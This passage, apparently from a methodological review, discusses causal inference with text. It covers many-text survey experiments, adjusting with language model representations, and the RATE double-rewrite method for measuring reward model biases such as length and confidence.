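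Fong and Grimmer's remedy is to use many texts per condition. They tried this in a survey experiment on American support for the Hong Kong protests, with 1,983 people in December 2019 and 2,072 in October 2020. Participants read a short text and rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they agreed that the United States should help the protesters. The attribute of interest was whether the text mentioned a commitment the United States had made to Hong Kong in a 1992 law. Fong and Grimmer used speeches in Congress to identify six other arguments that often accompany this one, such as the protesters' bravery and the security threat from China. They combined the arguments at random. The commitment appeared with one or two others, and the comparison texts contained two others or, in the second run, sometimes three. The commitment argument alone had 100 wordings, which differed in how they named the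 law, when they said it passed and what they said it protected. The design allowed 555,660 possible texts.

Mentioning the commitment raised agreement by 5.2 points in the first run (standard error 1.7) and 2.7 points in the second (standard error 1.2). None of the other six arguments had a statistically significant effect in either run.

In the first run, every text with three arguments mentioned the commitment, so texts that mentioned it tended to be longer. The second run varied commitment and length independently, and the estimate was about half as large. But that drop could easily be chance, and the other arguments also made texts longer without raising agreement, so length probably doesn't explain the result.

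With many texts, researchers can address some objections after the experiment. For example, many of the texts mentioned dates around 1990, which might make a commitment look either long-standing or obsolete. Fong and Grimmer coded the texts for dates, found that dates and the commitment tended to occur together, and added dates to the regression. The estimates barely changed, to 4.7 and 2.5 points. With a single pair of texts, they would have needed a new experiment to test this objection.

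This works only for attributes that someone thinks of and that vary separately across the texts. If a researcher writes a hundred hedged versions of an answer and all are longer than the original, the effect of hedging still cannot be separated from the effect of length.

### When tone belongs to the attribute

With many texts, researchers can also adjust for too much. For example, a negative advertisement usually has a negative tone. Fong and Grimmer argue that this tone is a consequence of the type of advertisement and therefore part of the treatment, even if a writer could deliver an attack in a cheerful tone.

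The argument follows the standard rule against adjusting for consequences of a treatment, but that rule is hard to apply to a finished text, where everything is present at once and somebody has to decide what is a consequence of what. Fong and Grimmer don't seem to apply it consistently. They also studied ratings of 752 of Donald Trump's tweets, on a scale from −200 to 200. Democrats rated tweets attacking the media or Hillary Clinton 45 points lower, with the tweets' other topics held fixed. Fong and Grimmer worried that negative sentiment might be a confounder, and adjusting for it reduced the difference to 34 points. But if a negative tone is part of a negative advertisement, negative sentiment is surely part of an attack on Hillary Clinton. The adjustment therefore changed the comparison from attacks as Trump usually wrote them to attacks against other tweets of similar sentiment.

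Researchers who study hedging have to make the same choice about the extra words it usually adds.

### What readers infer beyond the text

Readers also draw conclusions about things that a text leaves out. For example, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, note that calling a hypothetical country "a democracy" changes people's beliefs about where it is. An experiment has information equivalence if its versions differ only in what they lead readers to believe about the attribute under study. English and Nielsen (2024), in *The Fundamental Problem of Interpretive Inference*, discuss an influential study that used this label to test how democracy affects support for war. Its participants may also have made assumptions about the country's alliances and the make-up of its population.

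This problem is different from aliasing, and either can occur without the other. Readers may infer several things from a single word, even when that word is the only difference between two texts. Two advertisements can also differ in a dozen ways even if readers infer nothing beyond what is written.

When rating answers, for example, a rater may take a confident tone as a sign of correctness. Whether this is a problem for an experiment depends on the claim. If the claim is that confident wording raises ratings, the inference is part of the effect, because it is one way the wording raises them. But if the claim is that raters value confidence for its own sake, the inference is a rival explanation. English and Nielsen make a similar point about experiments that use names such as Emily and Latoya to signal race. Readers may also infer social class from the name, and whether that is a problem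 depends on what the researcher meant by race.

One remedy is to supply the missing fact, for example by telling raters that a fact-checker has confirmed the answer. Dafoe and colleagues prefer to embed a natural experiment in the scenario, so that the attribute arises by chance and raters can't infer much from it. Raters might learn that a coin toss decided whether an editor made the answer sound confident. Fong and Grimmer object that this is often impossible with text, and that even a successful version relies on the strong assumption that the effect doesn't vary. Mentioning the coin toss would also draw raters' attention to tone, which they might otherwise have ignored.

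### Which mix of texts to average over

When an experiment varies several attributes, researchers usually report an average marginal component effect (AMCE) for each one. To calculate the AMCE of confidence, they find how much confidence changes the rating at every combination of the other attributes and then average the results:

AMCE = Σ share(c) × [mean rating with the attribute, given c − mean rating without it, given c],

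where c runs over the combinations of other attributes. The researcher chooses the shares of the other measured attributes, and the collection of texts determines those of the unmeasured ones. If the attribute has the same effect at every combination, the shares don't matter. Otherwise they are part of the question.

Lin and colleagues similarly distinguish between natural and isolated effects. The natural effect of an attribute includes the effects of everything that usually comes with it. The isolated effect is the difference in responses to texts with and without the attribute when both groups of texts have the same mix of other language, which the researcher has to specify. In the campaign example, the natural effect is −10.7 points, and there are many isolated effects.

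| Mix of other content | Share about policy | Isolated effect of negativity |
|---|---|---|
| As in the negative advertisements | 25% | −6.5 points |
| As in all the advertisements | 50% | −8.0 points |
| As in the advertisements that aren't negative | 67% | −9.0 points |
| Policy only | 100% | −11.0 points |

All of these figures come from the same voters and advertisements. The −6.5 is how much the negative advertisements that ran changed turnout by being negative. The −9.0 would be more useful to someone considering making the remaining advertisements negative. The −10.7 is a valid prediction of the difference in turnout between readers of a typical negative advertisement and readers of a typical advertisement of another kind, but it would be a mistake to attribute that difference to negativity alone.

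The mix of correct and wrong answers in an experiment can reverse the sign of an attribute's average marginal component effect (AMCE). Suppose confidence adds 2 points to the rating of a correct answer and subtracts 2 from the rating of a wrong one, because the raters check facts. The AMCE of confidence is then 1.2 if 80% of the answers are correct and −1.2 if 20% are. If exactly half were correct, the AMCE would be zero, although confidence changes every rating.

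Ayers, Sanford and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks*, consider it hard to verify that an influential feature found by searching a collection of texts is independent of everything else in the text. They sensibly recommend a controlled experiment, such as one comparing two texts that differ only in whether they include dates. This comparison would give the effect of dates in one particular text, and estimating an average marginal component effect (AMCE) would take many such pairs.

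### Adjusting with a language model's internal state

Writing hundreds of thousands of balanced texts isn't always practical. Researchers can instead have a language model write the texts, then use the numbers inside the model to adjust for whatever else changed. Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, do this with Llama 3, an open model whose internal state anyone can inspect. If researchers already have texts, the model can repeat them word for word instead of writing new ones.

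Adjusting for all of the internal state would leave nothing to compare, as with any full representation of a text. Imai and Nakamura therefore train a small neural network to compress the internal state into a summary, called a deconfounder, and to predict from it how readers would respond with and without the attribute. Because the network is given the attribute separately, the summary can leave out information that only indicates whether a text has it. They then use the summary to estimate each text's probability of having the attribute, and combine these probabilities with the predicted responses. Some earlier methods also trained the summary to predict the attribute, which puts back the information that destroys overlap.

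The method rests on an assumption called separability. The other features that affect readers must not fully determine the attribute, and changing the attribute must not force those features to change, though they may be correlated with it. In one example, the attribute is whether a sentence has a male pronoun and the confounder is whether it mentions a lawyer or doctor. The two tend to occur together, but changing "He is a lawyer" to "She is a lawyer" leaves the profession the same. In another example, the attribute is the title "Mr." and the confounder is a male pronoun. Changing "Mrs." to "Mr." in "Mrs. Park loves her children" also requires changing "her" to "his", so separability fails.

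This is close to Woodward's requirement of independent fixability, and the same pairs of attributes meet or fail both requirements. For example, confidence and correctness about the subject can be varied separately, but agreement with a given claim and correctness about that claim cannot.

Imai and Nakamura tested the method on 4,000 generated biographies of politicians with simulated responses, so they knew the true effect, which was between 10 and 20 points. In the separable case, the attribute was a military background and the confounders were another topic and the biography's sentiment. In the inseparable case, the attribute and one of the confounders were two topics that shared many characteristic words. The table shows the average error in points.

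| Confounding | Separable: no adjustment | Separable: their method | Inseparable: no adjustment | Inseparable: their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3.6 | −0.3 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Moderate | 8.0 | −1.1 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| Strong | 86.0 | −14.6 | 44.0 | 76.3 |

When the attributes were separable, the method removed most of the bias, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in 88% to 95% of runs. Under strong confounding, however, the remaining error was about as large as the effect. When the attributes were inseparable, the method did worse than no adjustment, and none of its intervals contained the true effect. Those intervals were also much narrower than the unadjusted ones, which could give a researcher false confidence in the estimate.

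One warning sign is that many of the estimated probabilities of having the attribute are close to zero, as they were in the inseparable case. It's harder to check that changing the attribute leaves the other features unchanged. Imai and Nakamura suggest asking a person or a language model to change only the attribute, collecting new responses and seeing whether the estimate stays about the same. This is sensible, but it requires the clean edit that the method was meant to replace.

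They also reanalyzed the Hong Kong experiment and estimated effects of 6.2 and 2.0 points, close to Fong and Grimmer's 5.2 and 2.7. Two earlier methods gave 27 and 24 points for the first run, so the new method avoided the spuriously large effects that the older ones produced. But Fong and Grimmer had designed their texts to keep confounding low, so this is a weak test of whether the method can remove confounding. They also applied it to a more realistic set of 5,291 ratings of real candidates' biographies and estimated that a military background raised ratings by 4.9 points out of 100. That estimate is plausible and in the same direction as an earlier analysis, but nobody knows the true effect.

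Estimating the effect of confidence with correctness as the confounder would require the summary to capture whether each answer is right, which is unlikely unless the language model has learned the relevant facts.

The method can also estimate the effect of a perceived attribute, such as how confident readers think an answer is, by using the wording as a source of variation in that perception. This requires the wording to affect ratings only through that perception. Imai and Nakamura admit that readers may respond to a feature without noticing it, and the halo effect is a good reason to expect this with tone.

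### Steering the model that writes the texts

In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) intervene on a language model's internal activity while it generates text. They use sparse autoencoders, networks that represent this activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any time. Many of these features seem to correspond to recognizable concepts.

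Their procedure starts with labelled texts, such as civil and uncivil comments at city council meetings. They find the features that best distinguish the two groups, and a researcher picks those that make sense as hypotheses. They then strengthen one feature by varying amounts while a language model writes responses. They measure how strongly the feature shows up in each finished text and compare the top fifth with the bottom fifth. A second language model screens out incoherent texts. They produced 607,500 texts this way with three language models.

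Feldman and colleagues accept that steering is likely to change related attributes as well as the target, so they also adjust for a numerical representation of each text. The full representation predicts the treatment almost perfectly, which leaves little overlap between treated and untreated texts. To restore overlap, they subtract the part of each number in the representation that the treatment predicts.

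Subtracting the part of a representation that the treatment predicts probably leaves too little to adjust for. Suppose steering a model towards confidence also makes its answers warmer, so that the confident answers average 7 for warmth and the others average 5, and raters give an extra point for each unit of warmth. Since the treatment has only two values, the part of warmth that it predicts is each group's average. After the subtraction, both groups average zero, and the representation no longer shows that the confident answers were warmer. The two points that raters gave for warmth therefore remain in the estimated effect of confidence. Similarly, Neubrander and colleagues found that removing all information about an attribute from a representation worked no better than making no adjustment.

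A theorem in the paper shows that the error is at most 2Lδ, where δ is how far the other attributes still differ between the groups after adjustment and L is how sharply responses change with those attributes. In the warmth example, δ is 2 and L is 1, so the limit is 4 points, while the actual error is 2. The limit is small only if steering changed little besides the intended attribute or the adjustment removed nearly all the other differences. Researchers can't check this from the data they have, because finding δ requires separate measurements of the other attributes.

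In simulations, subtracting the treatment information reduced the error substantially. But Feldman and colleagues generated the simulated responses from the representation after the subtraction, so anything the subtraction removed, like the difference in average warmth, had no effect on the responses. The simulations therefore couldn't reveal the problem. Feldman and colleagues didn't test the procedure on human readers.

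The two approaches thus tolerate different kinds of entanglement. Imai and Nakamura's method allows strong correlation between attributes, provided that the attributes are separable and the summary captures the confounders. Feldman and colleagues' method requires that the differences steering creates in other attributes either be small or remain in what is left of the representation.

### How much the omitted language could matter

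No representation captures everything in a text, so it helps to know how much an omission could change the result. Lin and colleagues derive a limit:

|bias| ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D.

Here σ is the typical error in predicting the outcome from the attribute and the representation. The quantity ν reflects how heavily the analysis has to weight unusual texts, and it grows as overlap gets worse. C_Y and C_D describe how much the omitted language would help explain the outcome and the weights. The researcher can estimate σ and ν from the data but has to make assumptions about C_Y and C_D.

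Dividing the size of the estimated effect by σ × ν gives the robustness value. If an attribute seems to add 2 points, with σ = 2.5 and ν = 2, the robustness value is 0.4. Omitted language could then reverse the sign of the effect only if the product of C_Y and C_D exceeded 0.4. A richer representation might reduce σ to 2 but raise ν to 5 because it predicts the attribute almost perfectly. The robustness value would then fall to 0.2, even though the representation omits less language.

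Lin and colleagues tried this on Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide and tirzepatide, for which a clinical trial provided a benchmark. They estimated the difference between the drugs with a range of representations, from simple word lists to language model embeddings. Every 95% confidence interval included both the trial's result and zero, so the data were too noisy to show which representation was best. The robustness values did differ somewhat between representations, and one of the two highest belonged to a representation whose estimate was very close to the trial's result.

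To judge whether that value was high enough, they left out word categories that should matter, such as exercise and healing, and measured how much explanatory power was lost. They also masked the drug names, body weights and words like "gain" and "loss". In each case, an omission of the same size would not have reversed the sign of the estimate. This is reassuring if whatever is missing matters no more than what they removed. An analyst studying confidence could run the same check by leaving out formality or length, but if the representation never captured correctness, those omissions would show little about how much correctness matters.

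## Rewriting a response to change one attribute

The methods described so far estimate how an altered version of a text would have scored, because that version doesn't exist. Since a reward model can score any text, a researcher can instead have that version written and score it directly. To test whether a reward model favours confidence, they would take a hedged answer, produce a confident version that is otherwise the same, and compare the scores. The two versions are called a counterfactual pair.

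People can write such pairs, but language models do it much more cheaply. Reber and colleagues, who presented RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) at a machine learning conference in 2025, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rewrite responses. For example, they told it to make a response positive or negative "but change *nothing* else". Having it rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60. GPT-4o was good at changing the sentiment but less good at keeping everything else the same.

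### Why rewrites change other attributes

In one experiment, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". They had GPT-4o rewrite it so that it no longer started with a vowel, but GPT-4o also corrected every typo, and the new version began "Great to see some of my favorite stars". A reward model's score for the review rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Changing the first letter is unlikely to have raised the score by two points, so the rise almost certainly came from the corrected spelling.

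A language model doesn't edit a text in place, as a person with a pen would. It writes the whole response again, piece by piece, and its training makes tidy text more likely than a faithful copy of somebody's mistakes. Tone and meaning can change in the same way. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave three language models 86 essays that students had written in 2021, together with an expert's comments, and asked for several kinds of revision. Even when they asked only for grammar corrections, the models changed the meaning significantly. One student had argued that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. The grammar edit dropped the "perhaps" and stated that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which is the opposite argument. (The expert's comments may have encouraged larger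 changes than a bare instruction would have.)

The students' own revisions were smaller and more varied, while the models all changed the essays in much the same way. That uniformity is bad for writers but useful for measurement, because if every rewrite makes the same change, a researcher can remove its effect by comparing two rewrites.

Some unintended changes depend on which attribute the model is asked for. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, asked three language models to respond in each of twelve styles, and had one of those models compare the results with responses written without a style instruction. The concise responses were rated more expert in only 25.6% of comparisons and more helpful in 23.2%. Responses in a detailed or expert style were usually longer.

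Asking for both attributes at once did not reliably help. When Cho and colleagues told Llama 3 to be concise and expert, its responses looked more expert than ordinary ones but were not more concise. But when they asked another model to be polite and efficient, its responses were both. These models were writing new responses and had not been told to keep everything else the same, so a careful rewrite might have fewer side effects. Even so, shortening an answer is still likely to make it look less expert, and lengthening it is likely to make it look more expert.

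### Comparing a rewrite with a second rewrite

Reber and colleagues compare three ways of estimating an attribute's effect on the reward. The naive estimator uses only the original responses:

naive estimate = mean of R(x, y) with the attribute − mean of R(x, y) without it.

Here R(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x. In the 1,000-response example, confidence had no effect, but this comparison made it look valuable.

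The single-rewrite estimator compares each original with a rewritten version. Write Re(y, 1) for a rewrite of y that has the attribute and Re(y, 0) for one that lacks it. The estimated effect for one response is

- R(x, y) − R(x, Re(y, 0)) if the original has the attribute;
- R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, y) if it doesn't.

RATE has the language model rewrite the response a second time, back to the original value of the attribute, and compares the two rewrites:

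- R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0)) if the original has the attribute;
- R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if it doesn't.

The double-rewrite estimate does not use the original response's score. In the example with the typos, the second rewrite began "It was great to see some of my favorite stars", so it started with a vowel again but kept the correct spelling. It scored −5.6, the same as the first rewrite. For this review, the estimated effect of starting with a vowel is −2 points with a single rewrite and zero with a double rewrite.

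Averaging the effect over responses that already have the attribute gives the average effect on the treated (ATT), and averaging it over the others gives the average effect on the untreated (ATU). The average treatment effect weights these two by the number of responses in each group. The ATT and ATU can differ a lot. For example, removing confidence from answers that have it may lower their ratings more than adding confidence to the others would raise theirs, perhaps because the two groups deal with different subjects.

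The distinction also explains when a single rewrite is most misleading. If the rewrite also corrects typos, an attribute looks better when the rewrite adds it and worse when the rewrite removes it. If these two groups of responses are the same size and have equally many typos, the resulting errors in the estimates cancel in the overall average but remain in each group's average. If one group has more typos, the overall average is wrong too.

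### When the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that the double rewrite works under two assumptions. They divide everything about a response into the attribute W, other attributes Z that rewriting never affects (such as topic or language), and attributes ξ that it may affect (such as spelling).

- **Rewrite errors don't depend on the direction.** After any rewrite, ξ is a random draw from the same distribution, whether the rewrite added the attribute or removed it. GPT-4o doesn't have to correct every typo, as long as it is no more likely to correct them when making a review positive than when making it negative.
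- **The reward is additive.** It is the sum of one part that depends on W and Z and another that depends on ξ: R = A(W, Z) + B(ξ), for a given prompt.

By the theorem, all three RATE averages are unbiased if the reward is also bounded, the responses are a random sample from some population, and some responses have the attribute while others lack it. Their typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses, so quadrupling the number of responses halves the error.

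The rewrite with the attribute has a reward of A(1, Z) + B(ξ₁), and the rewrite without it has a reward of A(0, Z) + B(ξ₂). Because ξ₁ and ξ₂ come from the same distribution, B(ξ₁) and B(ξ₂) are equal on average, so the average difference in reward is A(1, Z) − A(0, Z). A perfect edit of the original response would produce the same difference, because it would leave ξ unchanged and B would cancel.

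Besides direction, the first assumption requires that the second rewrite leave the text no more altered, on average, than the first one did. The assumption fails if each rewrite polishes the text a little further. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024), language models reworked texts 50 times in a row, each time starting from the previous version. The texts' length, difficulty and tone often kept changing well after the first version, though less so when the models were told to rephrase without changing the meaning.

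The problem can appear after only two rewrites, far fewer than 50, as a sample printed by Reber and colleagues shows. The original answer, about why shaking your limbs feels good after stretching, contains a leftover marker where a web link used to be. GPT-4o kept the marker when it lengthened the answer and dropped it when it shortened the long version. The rewards were 0.113 for the original, 0.127 for the long version and 0.138 for the final short one. The single-rewrite comparison, between the long version and the original, suggests that greater length raised the reward by 0.013. The double-rewrite comparison, between the long version and the final short one, suggests that greater length lowered it by 0.011, but part of that difference may be due to the marker.

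Suppose the second rewrite always adds polish that raises the score by another 0.2 points. When an answer starts out hedged, its twice-rewritten version is the hedged one, so RATE underestimates the effect of confidence by 0.2. When an answer starts out confident, RATE overestimates the effect by 0.2. These errors cancel in the overall average if the two groups are the same size, but they make the ATT and ATU differ by 0.4 even if confidence has the same effect on every answer. A researcher could check for this error by having the model rewrite the text a third time. Without the error, comparing the second and third versions should give the same estimate as comparing the first and second.

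### Tests with a known answer

To check the method, Reber and colleagues needed attributes whose true effect they could be fairly sure of. In the vowel experiment, they added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel, and gradually raised the share of misspelled words. Typos should lower a reward model's score, but the first letter should not affect it. As the typos increased, the naive and single-rewrite estimates of the vowel's effect became more and more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

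A second test replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, which scores how positive a text is, so length should hardly affect its scores. The researchers selected about 9,000 film reviews in different proportions. At one extreme, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. At the other, all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones short. The naive estimate of length's effect rose steeply as length and sentiment became more correlated, because it included the effect of sentiment. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, though the single-rewrite estimate, unlike the double-rewrite one, became slightly more negative as the correlation grew.

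A third test used 5,148 responses from HelpSteer and a real reward model, ArmoRM. Nobody knows the true effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores, but it shouldn't depend on which responses the researcher selects. As Reber and colleagues strengthened the correlation between helpfulness and complexity in the sample, the naive estimate of this effect increased, while the rewriting estimates stayed nearly constant.

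These tests show that RATE resists confounding in the original responses, which is the main problem with the naive comparison. They are a weaker test of the rewrites themselves. Typos are an ideal case for the double rewrite because GPT-4o corrects them when rewriting in either direction and never puts them back.

### How much of the length bias remained

Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to several leading reward models of the time, using film reviews, HelpSteer responses and answers to questions from an internet forum. The naive estimates were much larger than the double-rewrite ones for length, complexity and helpfulness, but smaller for sentiment. The researchers conclude that the well-known length bias of reward models may be mostly an artifact of naive comparisons.

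One of the models, from NCSOFT, was meant to correct several biases of an earlier reward model, FsfairX, including a preference for long responses. By the naive comparison, it was a clear improvement. According to RATE, FsfairX had less of this bias than the naive comparison suggested, and the newer model may also have begun to penalise complexity.

The conclusion about length is plausible, because long answers in a dataset usually contain more information, while GPT-4o was instructed to add only length. The naive estimate correctly describes how much higher the long answers in these datasets score, while the double-rewrite estimate is closer to the effect of extra words alone. People who complain about length bias usually mean the second effect. However, the finding covers a handful of models from before 2025, and other reward models may well have a real length bias.

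The smaller estimates for helpfulness are harder to interpret, because the method needs the second rewrite to restore the attribute that the first one removed. In one printed sample, a helpful summary of treatments for anxiety had a reward of 0.164. GPT-4o made it unhelpful by reducing it to "There are pills and talking", which scored 0.047. When told to make this helpful again, GPT-4o could not restore the lost information and asked what the reader needed to know about pills, which scored 0.040. For this response, RATE therefore finds that helpfulness slightly lowers the reward.

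Seven of the eight helpfulness samples that Reber and colleagues print start with a helpful response. The average effect in those seven is about 0.038 with the single rewrite and almost exactly zero with the double rewrite. Seven responses are weak evidence, and the single-rewrite figure has its own bias. But if failed restorations are common, they would explain part of the drop in the estimated effect, and the true effect of helpfulness on reward may be larger than RATE estimates. The problem should be smaller for attributes such as tone, which a rewriter can restore without the information that the first rewrite deleted.

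### When a fact comes and goes with confidence

Entangled attributes are a harder test of the first assumption than typos are. Suppose the true effect of confidence on a reward model's score is 0.5 points. Every rewrite fixes typos, which adds 1 point. Making an answer confident also adds a fact worth 0.8 points, and making it hedged removes that fact. For example, "I think the bridge opened in 1932" might become "The bridge opened in March 1932", then lose the month when a second rewrite restores the hedge. The table starts from a hedged answer with typos and a reward of 3, and its last column shows what happens if the second rewrite keeps the month.

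| Version of the answer | Reward if hedging removes the fact | Reward if the fact stays |
|---|---|---|
| Original, hedged, with typos | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| First rewrite, confident | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Second rewrite, hedged | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| **Single-rewrite estimate** | **2.3** | **2.3** |
| **Double-rewrite estimate** | **1.3** | **0.5** |

The single-rewrite estimate for confidence includes the effects of the typos and the fact, along with confidence's own 0.5 points. The double rewrite removes the effect of the typos because both rewrites have correct spelling, but it removes the effect of the fact only if both rewrites contain it. In general, the double rewrite cancels changes that persist across both rewrites but not changes that reverse with the attribute.

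Even if the added fact survives the second rewrite, its effect cancels only for answers that were originally hedged. If the original is confident, the first rewrite hedges it without adding anything, and the second makes it confident again and adds the fact. Only the confident version contains the fact, so the estimate is again 1.3. In a dataset with equal numbers of hedged and confident answers, the overall estimate would be 0.9, almost twice the true effect.

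The available checks would not detect a fact that the first rewrite adds and the second removes. Reber and colleagues recommend comparing the rewards of the originals with those of the twice-rewritten responses, since a perfect rewriter would restore the original scores. In the example, the original scores 3.0 and the second rewrite 4.0. The difference of 1 comes from the typos, which the method already handles, and does not reflect the fact, because the second rewrite has removed it. Checking whether the estimate depends on the mix of responses, as in the HelpSteer test, would also miss the problem. If hedging always removes the fact, the double rewrite gives the same wrong estimate, 1.3, for every mix.

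Reber and colleagues' samples include changes of both kinds. In one, the original response asked what the user meant by "task rabbit". GPT-4o made the response more positive by explaining the service, and kept the explanation when it made the response negative again. The single-rewrite estimate for this response is 0.031, but the double-rewrite estimate is 0.014 because both rewrites include the explanation.

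In another sample, the first rewrite turned a list of what a criminal justice degree can do for students into a list of what it cannot do. The second rewrite reversed this, so both rewrites changed the claim along with the sentiment. The double-rewrite estimate is 0.070, the largest of the ten samples in its table and slightly larger than the single-rewrite estimate. The reward model may have scored the negative version lower because of its tone, or because it gave a false or useless answer about the degree.

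*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used the double rewrite to study five attributes, including length. In its example of lengthening, the original sentence is about how exercise improves the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version adds jogging and cycling, a recommendation of 30 minutes a day and the stress hormone cortisol. If the second rewrite drops these details to shorten the answer, the comparison measures their value as well as the effect of length. The paper reports that models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, but this may not reflect a preference for length alone.

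The theorem also doesn't cover that percentage, because it is about average differences in reward. If length always adds 0.1 to the reward and other changes add or subtract 1 with equal probability, the average difference is still 0.1. But the longer version would win only half of the comparisons, while without the other changes it would win all of them.

Reber and colleagues describe their assumptions as merely sufficient and don't claim that they hold for every attribute. They present the theorem to show that imperfect rewrites can give a correct causal estimate in at least some situations. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but anyone who applies RATE to confidence has to find out separately whether the rewriter's other changes persist or reverse.

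### When confidence helps only correct answers

The second assumption can fail even if every off-target change persists. Suppose half of the original answers are wrong, and confidence adds 1 point to the reward of a correct answer but nothing to the reward of a wrong one. The true average effect of confidence is then 0.5 points.

If the rewriter leaves mistakes alone, RATE estimates this correctly, because the assumption allows the effect of confidence to vary with attributes that rewriting doesn't change, including correctness in this case. But a language model that knows the subject may correct a wrong answer while changing its tone. If it corrects every mistake in the first rewrite and keeps the correction in the second, RATE compares confident correct answers with hedged correct answers and reports an effect of 1. Although the corrections persist and don't depend on the direction of the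 rewrite, the estimate is wrong because they changed the effect of confidence.

If confidence also took 1 point away from wrong answers, the true average effect would be zero, but RATE's estimate would still be 1. In general, the double rewrite measures an attribute's effect on the kind of text the rewriter produces, which is tidy and probably more accurate than the original. This doesn't affect the estimate when the attribute changes the reward by the same amount in both kinds of text. A rewriter with more factual knowledge could make the problem worse, since it would correct more mistakes.

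Researchers can check whether the rewriter corrected mistakes by having someone mark the originals and both rewrites as correct or wrong. If it corrected many answers, researchers could instruct it to preserve mistakes, or limit their conclusion to correct answers. They can't use the scores of the original wrong answers to measure how hedging affects wrong answers, because they have no hedged or confident version with the same mistake to compare.

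### How the instruction defines the attribute

The rewriting instruction largely determines what the attribute is. Reber and colleagues compare telling a model to make a response "more helpful" with telling it to do so by "providing additional relevant information or clarification". The first instruction leaves the method to the model, while the second makes extra information part of helpfulness, so a new fact in the rewrite is no longer an off-target change.

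The same is true of confidence and the added month. A more certain tone alone raises the reward by 0.5, so the month is an error when measuring the effect of tone. But a developer may want to know how the reward would change after telling a language model to sound more confident. If the model tends to add facts when told this, 1.3 is a better prediction, provided the spelling is already correct. A paper that reports "the effect of confidence" should therefore print the instruction and some of the rewrites.

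Reber and colleagues reply that ambiguity about interventions is unavoidable in causal inference, and that plain language lets researchers describe an attribute as precisely as they can. They recommend writing an instruction, reading the results, revising the instruction and repeating. This is how they found that GPT-4o often answered a question when it was supposed to rewrite it, so they added an instruction not to. They also found that some texts can't sensibly have certain attributes. When asked to give negative sentiment to a neutral question about folding clothes, GPT-4o described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square".

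This answers the charge of vagueness reasonably well, but instructions that target the same attribute can still be ambiguous in different ways and have different effects. A researcher could measure these differences by running the procedure with several instructions, such as one to delete hedges, one to use emphatic words and one to sound like an expert. Researchers should also settle on their instructions before they see any rewards. Otherwise they may keep revising them until the estimate matches what they expected.

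In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that attributes chosen in advance are too coarse to capture what a reward model responds to. They train a language model to compare a high-scoring response with a low-scoring one and propose narrower behaviours that might explain the difference. A rewriter then adds each behaviour to the low-scoring response, which should raise its reward, and removes it from the high-scoring one, which should lower its reward. In the best result for the reward model FsfairX, both predictions were right for 48% of the proposed behaviours, up from 32% before the language model learned from such tests.

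Requiring both predictions to hold protects against being misled by typo correction, because fixing typos raises the reward whether the rewriter adds or removes the behaviour, which tends to make the second prediction fail. It doesn't protect against side effects that reverse with the edit. Suppose the rewriter adds a valuable fact whenever it adds the behaviour and removes that fact whenever it removes the behaviour. The behaviour then passes both tests even if it has no effect on the reward itself.

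### Checking rewrites without a correct version

Judging how good a rewrite is would require comparing it with the ideal counterfactual, a text that differs from the original only in the attribute being changed, but no such text is available. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which uses rewritten answers to train reward models, calls producing ideal counterfactuals intractable and relies on approximations instead.

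Reber and colleagues accept that rewrite quality has no ground truth and is subjective, but say that in practice it isn't hard to judge by looking at the rewrites. That is probably true of the target attribute. However, they also say that reading is less effective for detecting off-target changes, which are what bias the estimate. A reader will easily see that an answer has become more confident, but may not notice that it now gives the month.

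One way to get a correct counterfactual is to generate both texts from a known causal model. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) first specifies how attributes such as age, education and work experience affect one another. It then draws a value for each, and GPT-4o writes a personal statement from the full list. To make the counterfactual, it changes one value, updates the others that depend on it, and has GPT-4o write the statement again with the same template and the same invented author. The difference between another model's predictions for the two texts serves as the reference effect.

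Toker and colleagues compared several methods with these references. Editing the text with a language model gave an average error of 0.55, where 0 is perfect, while the best matching method, which finds a similar existing text, gave 0.34. Language model edits had done better than matching in an earlier benchmark, where people wrote the counterfactuals by editing short restaurant reviews, so which method does better depends on which texts count as correct.

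Neither benchmark settles whether RATE works for confidence. In Toker and colleagues' references, changing one attribute can change others, so a different gender can bring a different education, whereas RATE tries to hold those other attributes fixed. Toker and colleagues also tested single edits rather than double rewrites, and GPT-4o may word two statements differently in ways that the recipe doesn't mention. But the same approach could provide a better test than planted typos. Researchers could build a scoring rule that gives a known number of points for confidence and for each fact, then check whether the double rewrite recovers the number for confidence.

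In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested whether a targeted edit has more effect than an arbitrary one. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, a language model changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, it changed 14.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant. They also reanalyzed an earlier study of how patients' gender and writing style affect medical advice. When they compared that study's edits with paraphrases that changed about as many words, only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect.

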